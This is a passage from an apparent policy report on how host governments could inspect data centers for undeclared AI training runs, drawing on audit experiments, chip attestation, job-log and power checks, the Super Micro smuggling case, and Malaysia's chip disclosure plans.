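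News of audits also affected places that had not been audited. Avis and colleagues found that each additional audited neighbor reduced corruption by 7.5% in Brazilian municipalities with a local AM radio station and by 10.4% in those with local television. They found no such effect where there was no local media. Radio stations were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the municipalities may explain some of this, though the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for income, education and urbanization. A host government should therefore publish how many data halls it inspected and what penalties it imposed, which it can do without revealing a developer's plans.

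### Random or targeted visits

Inspections can work much better when officials who know where to look choose the sites than when sites are chosen at random. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the rate of inspections at some plants, and required it to assign the extra visits at random. The sample was 960 plants, according to a summary with the same title by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in field experiments. Inspectors visited and cited the selected plants more than twice as often as the others, but the plants' compliance rose only slightly.

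The extra visits probably achieved little because they seldom reached the worst polluters. When officials chose which plants to visit, they visited half of them less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that visits chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. That estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits achieved little. The officials' judgment was also far from perfect because they had poor information about each plant's pollution.

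OSHA is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and, even with the help of state agencies, visits fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to find the workplaces where a visit would help most. Choosing those with the highest predicted number of injuries would have done nearly as well. These are also simulations, but they use data from inspections that OSHA assigned at random. Without random assignment, the researchers would have had difficulty working out where visits helped.

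A host government would at first have much less information than OSHA, which had years of injury records, or Gujarat's officials, who already knew many of their plants. An inspectorate that makes ten visits a year would have only 100 results after a decade, far too few to train a useful prediction model. The companies' reports could also be misleading. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that choosing workplaces by reported injury rates sends OSHA to many firms that obey the law and misses some that report falsely. This is a bigger problem for a reporting duty, because the companies the host most wants to find are the ones whose reports look harmless.

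A developer, unlike a factory, can also respond to targeting by moving to another site. Suppose officials suspect 11 of a country's 55 data centers, and there is a 60% chance that a hidden run is at one of the 11. Each suspected site is then three times as likely as the average site to contain the run, the same factor as in the Gujarat estimate. Suppose also that inspectors visit a different site each time and recognize the run from its records.

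| Ten visits a year | Chance of detection if the suspicion is sound | Chance if the developer avoids suspected sites |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 18% | 18% |
| Five to suspected sites, five random among the rest | 32% | 11% |
| All to suspected sites | 55% | 0% |

Making half of the inspections random and half targeted is a reasonable starting point. If inspectors find far more problems on targeted visits than on random ones, the government can target a larger share, but it should always keep some random visits. Choosing sites by lottery also limits favoritism, a benefit that neither the American nor the Indian estimates of averted harm include.

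### Who chooses and pays the inspectors

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two regions. For 233 of them, selected by lot, they made four changes:

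- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover proper measurements. Other plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, which usually was not.
- Independent engineers rechecked 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

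The engineers also rechecked some of the other plants, which showed how badly the old system worked. Auditors had reported most readings for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, as just below the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings at 75–100% of the limit | Rechecks at 75–100% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

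Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80% (23 percentage points, standard error 4). Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the plant wasn't their customer. This makes it unlikely that the new system worked merely by attracting more honest firms.

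The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (standard error 0.10), but that estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to 0.11 (standard error 0.06), which is not quite significant by the usual test. The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Accuracy pay probably helped, since reported pollution jumped when it began, but there was no separate lottery to confirm this.

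About 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a typical year, and the new arrangement did not significantly change that share. The dirtiest plants seem to have been among those that submitted nothing. A host that relies on reports therefore still needs a penalty for failing to submit them, even though better auditors improve the ones it receives.

Data center operators commonly choose and pay the auditors who certify their security. A host country that accepted similar certificates as proof that nobody was hiding a training run would recreate the system that failed in Gujarat. A central fund for inspections would cost the industry very little. If each inspection costs $50,000, as assumed earlier, ten visits and two rechecks would cost $600,000 a year. Across Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, that is 43 cents per kilowatt a year, compared with annual rent of $1,800 per kilowatt.

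Rotation alone would not be enough to prevent false reports. Gujarat already barred an audit firm from working at the same plant for more than three years in a row, and false reports were still common. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as is probably the case for a large computing cluster. A host country could randomly assign an inspector to a site for two years and have a different agency recheck a random fifth of the visits.

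A high penalty also raises the bribe that a developer would be willing to pay. If the fine for a hidden run is $250 million, a developer could be willing to pay up to that amount for an inspector's silence. If an inspector who takes the bribe has a 20% chance of getting caught and losing $1 million in future pay, the expected loss is only $200,000. No realistic salary or recheck rate could raise that loss enough to match the largest possible bribe. In Gujarat, by contrast, a plant could reportedly buy a favorable report for $200 to $300.

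Brazil's comptroller makes bribery harder by sending 10 to 15 auditors to each municipality, hiring them through competitive examinations, and paying them well. According to Avis and colleagues, an earlier study found no evidence that auditors had manipulated reports. A data center inspectorate could similarly send two or more people from different agencies. Sealed daily logs held outside the hall would help even more, because a bribed inspector could not remove them.

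### Surprise visits to Indian drug plants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects foreign plants that make medicines for the American market. It has usually announced these inspections, sometimes up to 12 weeks ahead, although its inspections inside the United States are mostly unannounced. In 2014 and 2015, its India office tried visits with little or no notice. The journalist Katherine Eban reported in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the share of inspections receiving the FDA's worst classification, which leads to enforcement action, rose by almost 60%.

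This large increase is much weaker evidence than the lotteries in California, Gujarat and Brazil, because the FDA did not choose at random which plants would receive notice. Surprise visits could plausibly explain the increase, since a plant with weeks to prepare can clean its equipment and rewrite its records. But the Indian drugmaker Ranbaxy had pleaded guilty to American criminal charges in 2013, so inspectors may have become stricter at the same time or begun choosing worse plants. FDA Law Blog found that some types of drug inspection in India and China had higher rates of adverse classifications over nine years, but its comparison doesn't separate announced visits from surprise ones.

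The FDA later planned another trial of unannounced foreign inspections, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that the agency follow leading practices in designing it. The most useful design would select plants at random and then randomly choose which of them received notice. A host country could do this with data centers at no extra cost. It would need several years of results, because five announced and five unannounced visits in a single year would reveal only a very large difference.

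### What follows a finding

In Gujarat, companies responded to the penalties that officials actually imposed. Duflo and colleagues found that closure warnings and orders to disconnect a plant's utilities made up fewer than 10% of officials' actions on violations of up to 1.5 times the pollution limit, but more than 70% on violations above ten times the limit. When auditors became more honest, only the dirtiest plants clearly reduced their emissions, and the number of readings within the limit hardly changed.

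The extra inspections in Gujarat failed for a related reason. They produced more citations, but in a 2014 draft of the inspection study, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average visit in the treatment group cost a plant only about half as much as an ordinary one, because it was less likely to catch an extreme polluter. A host that judged its inspectorate by the number of visits or warning letters could likewise mistake more activity for stronger enforcement.

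Audits in Brazil reduced corruption mainly through the courts. Having been audited before raised the likelihood of a police operation or a mayor's conviction by about 20%, and by 35% in municipalities with a judicial district. Avis and colleagues attribute 72% of the reduction in corruption to mayors' fear of legal and other costs unrelated to elections. In their model, increasing legal costs by 10% would reduce corruption by about 9.8%. Increasing the chance of an audit by 10% would reduce it by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors. The audit estimates depend on an assumption about how quickly mayors change their beliefs, so they don't establish whether the certainty of an audit matters more than the severity of the penalty.

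Before the first inspection, a host country should decide how it will respond to each type of finding. Disconnection is a realistic option, since about 10% of the plants in the auditor experiment had their utilities cut off in the year before it began. For an undeclared run, officials could suspend power to the tenant's machines the same day and fine the company after a hearing.

### From factories to data halls

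Inspectors in the four countries could see, measure or read the evidence, but in a data hall the evidence depends almost entirely on what the law requires companies to keep.

| Place | What inspectors examine | How long the evidence lasts |
|---|---|---|
| American workplace | Machines, safety guards, working methods | Until the employer changes them |
| Gujarat factory | Samples from chimneys and wastewater | Only while the plant pollutes |
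| Brazilian municipality | Contracts, receipts, buildings | Years |
| Indian drug plant | Equipment, production and test records | Years for records, if nobody destroys them |
| Data hall | Chips, usage logs, electricity readings | Years for logs, if the law requires copies outside the tenant's control |

Brazil's random audits of municipalities are the closest match to data center inspections. Auditors look for deliberate violations in the previous three or four years of records, and the money is often gone by the time they arrive, just as a training run may be over before an inspection. They need a week or two at each municipality. Ten audits on that scale would take 100 to 300 person-weeks a year, or two to seven full-time staff, rather than the single inspector suggested by the IAEA's average. Inspecting a data hall should take less time than auditing a town's budget, but one day may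 not be enough.

Surprise inspections are less useful at data centers because guards and locked cages delay the inspectors. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its filters for the day, but the engineers who rechecked the auditors' readings came without warning. At a data center, even an unannounced team has to pass a security desk, and a developer could stop a computing run remotely while the guards check the inspectors' papers.

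An 8% or 9% reduction in injuries or corruption is also hard to translate into hidden training runs. A workplace can remove some of its many hazards, but a developer either reports a flagship run or doesn't. Many employers in the American studies may also have fixed hazards they had overlooked, whereas a developer evading an export ban knows what it is hiding. The Brazilian results are somewhat encouraging on this point, because the audits reduced corruption but not mismanagement. They seem to have had more effect on deliberate violations than on careless ones.

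A host country with 55 data centers could not easily measure such an effect for itself. If 11 of them were breaking the rules and the government doubled its visits to a random half, each half would start with about five or six violators. Even if the extra visits persuaded three violators to comply, the government would have trouble distinguishing that effect from chance.

The host country could test its inspectors more directly by arranging for a cooperating tenant to carry out a harmless training run without declaring it, and telling only a judge and one senior official. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the authority secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Rechecking the readings served the same purpose in Gujarat, but a second inspector in a data hall could miss the same run as the first. If inspectors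 found five of ten planted runs, their true detection rate would probably lie between 19% and 81%. That range is wide, but it would be better than assuming that inspectors recognize every run.

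## What an inspector can establish on site

The detection rates given earlier depend on inspectors recognizing a training run from what they find in a data hall. A visit is a good way to count a tenant's chips. Inspectors learn less about who owns or uses the chips, and very little about what the chips were computing a month earlier. To establish that past use, they need records that the tenant created before it knew about the visit.

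### The inspection, step by step

Avellar and Grunewald describe a procedure for American officials who check exported chips. A host country could use most of it unchanged.

Before the visit, the company submits its export license, a statement of how it will use the chips, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and shipping and receiving logs. It also names the employees who will accompany the inspectors. American officials often lack a good list to check the inventory against, because export records add up everything a customer has ever received and don't show what is in the building today. A host country that collects monthly chip counts from tenants would have a better list.

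Asking for these papers a week ahead would reveal an unannounced visit, so the host should require every tenant to keep them on file and up to date all year.

Inspectors first compare staff identity documents with the names the company submitted. They then count the machines, choose a random sample, and compare its serial numbers with the inventory. AI servers commonly hold eight chips, so 5,000 chips would fill 625 servers, which two people could count in a morning. The serial number on the outside usually belongs to the server, so a technician has to open the case or query the machine through software to read the chips' serial numbers. Inspectors also look for signs that someone has moved a label and test whether the equipment works.

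A rough count can be useful even without a list. If a company bought 5,000 chips and its hall has room for only 500, inspectors have found a problem without checking serial numbers.

The inspectors take photographs that record the time and place, and save screenshots of the inventory system. Their report lists the serial numbers they checked, any discrepancies, the company's explanations and the inspectors' recommended follow-up. An inspection for undeclared training should also collect job logs and electricity readings for the whole period since the last visit.

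### Serial numbers and attestation

Anyone with a printer can make a serial-number sticker. Cryptographic attestation is a stronger check, in which the chip itself proves its identity:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate that matches it.
2. The inspector sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip uses its secret key to sign the number and sends back the result.
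4. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.

A replica fails attestation because it has no valid key, and a recorded answer fails because the number is different each time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening with serial numbers first and then confirming with attestation, because attestation takes more time and resources.

For this check to work, the chip has to be running, and the inspectors need legal authority to examine the machine as well as enter the cage. A dishonest tenant could forward the inspectors' random number to a real chip in another building and pass back its answer. Inspectors can make this harder by connecting their own computer directly to the server, then switching the server off to see whether the answers stop. A thief who extracted a chip's secret key could imitate the chip anywhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements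 About AI Development* identifies this as the main security problem for remote location checks. Even a correct answer proves only which chip is there, not who owns it or what it computes.

### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a Californian server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Super Micro is not a defendant. According to Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*, the indictment alleges that the men directed a Southeast Asian company to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and diverted at least $510 million of them to China.

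The men allegedly used non-working replicas to convince inspectors that the servers were still where they belonged. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, reports the prosecutors' claim that surveillance cameras recorded people using hair dryers to transfer labels and serial-number stickers. One of the manufacturer's own auditors allegedly skipped the audit for entertainment that the Southeast Asian company had paid for, and received photos and videos of the replicas instead. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Prosecutors also say that one of the men helped set up replicas in December 2025 and lied to visiting US Commerce Department officials, according to 聯合新聞網's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*.

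*Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one defendant, a broker, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 and that a court will sentence him in September 2027. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and the third man has not appeared in court. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave November 2 as the co-founder's trial date, but a Hindustan Times report from later that month mentions neither a trial nor a verdict. The charges against the co-founder and the third man remain unproven.

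Whatever the courts decide, inspectors can guard against each of the alleged tricks with little effort. They can request attestation from machines they choose themselves, take their own photographs, check everyone's identity and refuse hospitality.

The men allegedly wanted inspectors to see chips that were no longer there, but a developer hiding a training run would want inspectors to overlook chips that are there or mistake their purpose. Instead of a fake server, the developer could use a fake workload, switching its chips to a video-recommendation program before the inspectors reach the cage. Every chip would then pass attestation, and only the records from before the visit could reveal the run.

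### Four things to find out

| Question | How well a visit answers it | Best evidence | How a tenant could mislead inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips are present? | Well | The inspectors' own count, with attestation of a sample | Hide chips in an unlisted room |
| Whose are they? | Fairly well for the owner on paper, poorly for the user | Invoices, import records, customer contracts | Use a shell company |
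| Are they training a model? | Fairly well during a run, poorly afterwards without logs | Job logs and traffic between chips | Switch workloads or mislabel jobs |
| Does the run match its report? | Roughly | Chip-hours checked against bills and electricity use | Falsify logs or use other sites |

Inspectors have to count the chips on site because the number can't be worked out from an electricity meter. A reading of 10 megawatts could come from 5,000 B200 chips at high load, about 7,100 of the older H100s at high load, or a larger number of either at part load. The 5,000 B200s would perform about 1.6 times as many operations as the 7,100 H100s, so the same reading could also come from quite different training runs.

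**Ownership.** A serial number can lead inspectors to the first sale, but chips often pass through several resellers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters identify the parent companies, directors and main shareholders of high-risk customers and check them against American restriction lists. Inspectors can add local evidence, such as who pays for the electricity and whose employees hold entry badges. To identify a customer who only uses the chips remotely, they need the tenant's customer contracts.

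### Recognizing training

Power readings are the easiest evidence to obtain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of BLOOM, a language model that used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. That averages 150 kilowatts, or 1.5% of the supply to a 10-megawatt hall, which is too little to notice on the main meter. A training run for a flagship model would stand out, but so would other heavy computing. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings raise a false alarm. The readings are more useful for testing a specific claim. For example, a tenant that says its chips were idle for two months would have to explain why its circuits drew 10 megawatts during that time.

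An inspector can tell from the network cables whether the hall could support a large training run. In such a run, thousands of chips must constantly combine their updates to the model's weights. Serving a finished model requires much less communication, because each small group of chips can handle its own users' requests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* suggests using this difference by giving groups of, for example, 128 chips fast internal connections but only a slow connection to the outside.

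If a model has a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, sending one full update over an outside connection of one gigabit per second would take about 4.4 hours, and 10,000 updates would take about five years. The same connection could easily carry answers to users, since even 100,000 tokens a second, at 200 bytes each, would use only about a sixth of its capacity. Relying on a slow connection to limit training is less secure than this calculation suggests, because developers are learning to communicate less often during training and to compress what they send. Most halls built for AI also connect all their chips at high speed, which proves that the tenant could train a large model but not that it has done so.

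Job logs are the best evidence of how the chips were used. A program called a scheduler assigns chips to jobs and records which chips each job used and when it started and ended. A large pretraining run typically appears as one job, perhaps with restarts, that occupies thousands of chips for weeks, while inference appears as many smaller services that grow and shrink with demand. Training software also saves a copy of the model at regular intervals so that the run can resume after a fault. Inspectors can look for these copies, which appear as a series of very large files of equal size, without opening them.

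Since the tenant controls its logs, inspectors need other evidence to compare them with. Billing records work well when the tenant rents its chips to a customer, because the customer has paid the bill and has its own copy, but they don't help when a developer uses its own chips. Technicians are another source, since a night-shift employee may know, for example, that one customer has filled the hall since March. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* expects interviews and whistleblower programs to work well.

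Ansari notes that the H100 chip already counts its own operations and the data it exchanges with other chips. But Nvidia designed these counters to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware may be able to alter them. Software that recognizes training from such measurements has also not been systematically tested against customers who disguise the work.

### Checking a run against its report

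Avellar and Grunewald propose calculating each customer's computation from logs and bills, using the same hardware formula that gave about 3×10²⁵ FLOP for the example run. Inspectors can use this formula to check a developer's report. If a developer declared 8×10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, but the logs showed 5,000 B200 chips in use for 75 days, as in that example, the declared figure would mean the chips ran at only 11% of their peak speed instead of 40%. Faults and failed experiments could explain a low figure, but the inspectors would have good reason to ask for details.

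Inspectors can also add up the chip-hours used by declared jobs and check whether the remainder would be enough for a hidden run. Over 90 days, 5,000 chips provide 10.8 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs at least 1.23 million chip-hours with the chips running at full speed. A tenant that accounts for 89% of its chip-hours has therefore shown that the rest could not have produced such a run. If the chips might have used 8-bit precision, which doubles their speed, the tenant has to account for about 94%.

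This becomes much harder in a large hall. With 50,000 chips, the tenant would have to account for about 99% of its chip-hours, or 99.4% at 8-bit precision. Ordinary record-keeping errors could exceed the remainder. The inspectors also have to trust the description of each declared job, since a training run labeled "video recommendation" would pass the calculation. They could select a few jobs at random and repeat part of each on a separate computer, but both sides would have to trust that computer to keep the tenant's secrets, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* describes as difficult to achieve.

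Inspectors can partly check the logged chip-hours against electricity use. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the 75-day run would use about 18,000 megawatt-hours. If the meter recorded that much electricity but the logs record only half the run's chip-hours, the logs are probably incomplete.

If a developer split its run between countries, a visit can verify only the local part.

### Checks from a distance

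Some of what an inspector does on site is also possible from an office. Avellar and Grunewald rate the main options as follows.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Staff time and travel | Replicas and staged scenes |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Secure cameras | Fake video |
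| Live video tour | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staff time on both sides | Fake video |
| Random return of chips | High | Relatively invasive | Secure storage and trained staff | Replicas and swapped serial numbers |
| Location by signal delay | High | Not invasive | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers | Works only on connected chips |

The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgments, not test results. "High" means that shell companies, smugglers and state-linked buyers would all find a method hard to evade. All five ratings concern where the chips are. For finding out how customers use them, Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of computing time as medium and comparisons with a customer's line of business as low.

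In a live video tour, an employee carries a camera through the hall while the inspector gives directions. The inspector can ask the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code, which makes it harder to pass off a recording as live. AI programs that generate video in real time could still fake the scene. Each fixed camera can carry a digital certificate that proves which device took the pictures, and can watch another camera to reveal tampering. Between visits, a host could use video tours to follow up on small discrepancies.

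Signal delay can show that a chip is near a server. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometers away. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would take about 20 milliseconds to reply to a Singapore server. Adding delay only makes a chip look farther away. But real connections are slower than the physical limit, and Avellar and Grunewald note that someone could exploit the difference with a private fiber line. Someone could also take over one of the servers. Given these possibilities, "high" seems slightly too strong.

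Location checks are less useful to a host country such as Malaysia than to the United States, which wants to know whether chips have left Malaysia. The Malaysian government mainly wants to know what the chips are being used for. Checks based on signal delay also can't easily distinguish two buildings in Johor, because a difference of 10 kilometers changes the reply time by only a tenth of a millisecond.

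### What works now and what needs new hardware

Recent studies largely agree that governments can start checking data centers with existing tools. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* concludes that inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately, but that the vast majority of the other methods it covers need years of research. Ansari rates 20 hardware-related methods and judges provider records and basic power monitoring ready to use. Avellar and Grunewald consider all ten of their methods feasible within about a year.

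Avellar and Grunewald expect location checks to work with the security features of today's chips, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* says that chips likely need better protection against tampering. They differ largely because they consider different opponents. *Mechanisms* assumes that a powerful government is trying to cheat, whereas a host country will mostly face companies.

A reliable counter inside the chip would help most with undeclared training. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* gives a more optimistic estimate for one design, a secure processor that engineers would add to existing chips, which could take less than two years to develop and test. Adding it to chips already in use would avoid much of the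 wait, but as far as Ansari could establish, nobody had built a working prototype of an on-chip counter by April 2026. A host country should not delay its inspections until either device is ready. Ansari also argues that such devices need only make tampering visible, as nuclear safeguards do, because making tampering impossible is unrealistic.

### Staff and skills

No existing inspectorate does this work, so any staffing estimate rests on assumptions. If inspectors recognize half of the hidden runs they come across, a country with 55 sites needs 22 random visits a year for a 20% detection rate. Rechecking about a fifth of those visits adds four more. If each visit takes four people three days on site, plus 18 person-days for preparation, log analysis and the report, the 26 visits take 780 person-days, or about four full-time jobs at 200 working days a year.

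Spending half an hour on each of 200 tenants' monthly reports would fill most of another job. A lawyer, a specialist to maintain the sealed logs and a director would bring the staff to about eight, and ten would allow for illness and following up tips. At the $50,000 per inspection assumed earlier, 26 visits would cost $1.3 million a year, enough for ten people at $130,000 each, including travel and equipment. If all 117 of Malaysia's approved data centers were operating, the same detection rate would require 47 visits, 9 rechecks and twice the field staff.

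Each team needs four kinds of expertise:

- a data center engineer who can trace circuits, cooling and network cables
- someone who has run large training jobs and can read the logs
- an auditor who understands leases, invoices and company ownership
- an official who can deal with a refusal and keep evidence fit for court

Inspectors who have run training jobs will be the hardest to hire, because AI companies pay much more than governments. A small country would probably need only one or two and could borrow them from a university's computing center, provided they don't also work for a company they inspect.

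Private auditors could also do some of the inspections. Avellar and Grunewald recommend this for American export controls because the Bureau of Industry and Security has too few resources, and they doubt that even the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully solve this. The bureau would accredit the auditors, though no such system exists yet. A host country that used private auditors would need to assign and pay them itself, given what happened when factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors.

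### Keeping tenants' secrets in a shared hall

An inspection in a colocation data center could reveal information about companies that are not being inspected. A photograph of one cage may show the next tenant's equipment, and the operator's escort may learn how many chips a customer has. The inspectors' database would be valuable to competitors and thieves, since it would list where thousands of expensive chips are and how heavily they have been used.

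Simple rules reduce much of this risk. The operator's employees can take inspectors to the cage and then wait outside while the tenant's staff take over. Inspectors can use the authority's cameras, photograph only the machines in their sample and store the pictures on an encrypted device. In their report to the operator, they need to state only that an inspection took place.

Job logs are more sensitive because they may contain the names of customers and unreleased models. The tenant could replace the names with codes and show inspectors only each job's code, number of chips, and start and end times. The inspectors could then choose a few jobs at random and ask for the real names. The tenant should have to deposit a sealed list of those names before the inspectors choose, to stop it from inventing convenient answers.

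*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes extending this principle to everything that enters or leaves a computing cluster. A device on the network cables would hash all the traffic. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the tenant would keep the data. Later, the inspectors could select some hashes and have a secure facility check the matching data without showing it to them. If the tenant had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

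The device is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. In a shared hall, each tenant would need its own device to keep its records separate from other tenants' records. The device covers only the cables. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, so guards would still have to check what people carry out of the cage.

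## Whether host governments will use these tools

A host country can pass a sound inspection law and never use it, because the companies it would inspect are also customers it has worked hard to attract. Malaysia is the best test so far. It has drawn nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In November 2026, its government announced that operators would have to disclose their chips and electricity use. The government acted under American pressure and mainly to stop smuggling, and its stated aims did not include learning who trains large models.

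### Export permits without import records

Malaysia does not require a license to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to export American-made AI chips or ship them through the country. The trade ministry announced the rule on July 14, 2025. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, also dates it to that month, as does The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), a story from the Malaysian newspaper The Star. The Straits Times carried the same story in late November 2026 but wrongly dated the rule to July 2026.

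Officials can tell that chips have left without a permit only if they know how many arrived. On December 1, 2026, more than 16 months after the permit rule began, Malaysia's Investment, Trade and Industry Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked the United States for a list of buyers, The Straits Times reports in *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysia could make its own list by requiring an import permit, or a customs form that lists each chip's model and serial number.

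### Two weeks in the Megaspeed affair

American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with a Malaysian arm called Speedmatrix, diverted Nvidia chips to China. Johari, without naming a company, has described how a tenant can divert chips by renting space in a Malaysian data center, importing chips for it, and shipping them abroad without using them there.

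The case became a political scandal in early November 2026. Reports of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China briefly cost him his job. The Malaysian government's position then changed every few days:

- On November 10, Johari said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign government had made a formal request.
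- On November 12, he said he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own data centers. The same day he announced the plan for mandatory disclosure.
- On November 13, his ministry said it had not cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country.
- By November 19, Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, according to AsiaOne.
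- On November 24, the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist. Malaysia responded by telling data center operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services.

The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports the blacklisting and Malaysia's response. Malaysia acted against a sizable tenant within two weeks, so its government can clearly be firm with a customer. But it acted on an American list rather than its own findings. Six days earlier, Johari had said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in violation of American rules, and that "we cannot simply accuse". Megaspeed denies the allegations.

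The ministry also said that its regular monitoring includes "verification visits" to data centers where Speedmatrix is a tenant. Malaysian officials therefore already visit data centers. It is unclear how they choose the sites, whether they give notice, and what they check.

### The disclosure plan and the Data Centre Bill

The November 12 plan would require data center operators to disclose who they are, where their facilities are, how much electricity they use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips used for AI) they import. The plan appears to be separate from the Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill. Johari's ministry is responsible for the plan, while the Digital Ministry is drafting the Bill and expects to bring it to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. Some news reports discuss the two together, and the government could still merge them.

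Reports of Malaysia's plan up to December 1 mention no penalty for a missing or false disclosure and no authority to enter a building. Tom's Hardware warns in the headline of *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* that a lack of physical audits and differences in chips' actual power draw could undermine the plan. Both criticisms are fair, since an electricity meter can't confirm a declared number of chips.

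Later in November, Johari narrowed the plan to GPUs under American export control. That scope is enough to catch smugglers, but it doesn't cover Chinese-made chips, a gap noted earlier.

He also said that the ministry would collect information about customers "on an ongoing basis" under the new requirements. This could be the most valuable part of the plan, because the ministry does not yet know which Chinese companies use the country's data centers, and an official list of tenants would resolve much of the conflict among the available estimates. Several industry and government sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance leases about 90% of the computing capacity in Johor. A source familiar with DayOne, which operates two of the three large sites there, said that less than 40% of its 2.3 gigawatts of customer bookings went to ByteDance's TikTok, which used the space for ordinary processors.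 The Johor official in charge of investment was unsure how much capacity served companies that the United States restricts.

Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. He thought the immediate priority was to give them a secure and confidential way to report, which fits the experience with Europe's energy register.

Even if every operator complied, the plan would not reveal a training run. Suppose a tenant imports 5,000 B200 chips, declares them all and keeps them in Johor. The government would have everything it asked for, but it would not know whether the chips were recommending videos or training a flagship model. It would take little drafting to require developers to give notice of large training runs. Since the Bill is not due until 2027, Malaysia still has time to add this requirement, a penalty and a power to inspect.

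### The American rule on remote access

A week after Johari's announcement, the United States restricted the rental of computing power itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, does this in two ways.

One part applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States. A company needs a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another listed country. If a data center starts serving such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator needs the license. Most of the listed countries are under American arms embargoes.

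Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any purpose now requires a license, because the Bureau considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

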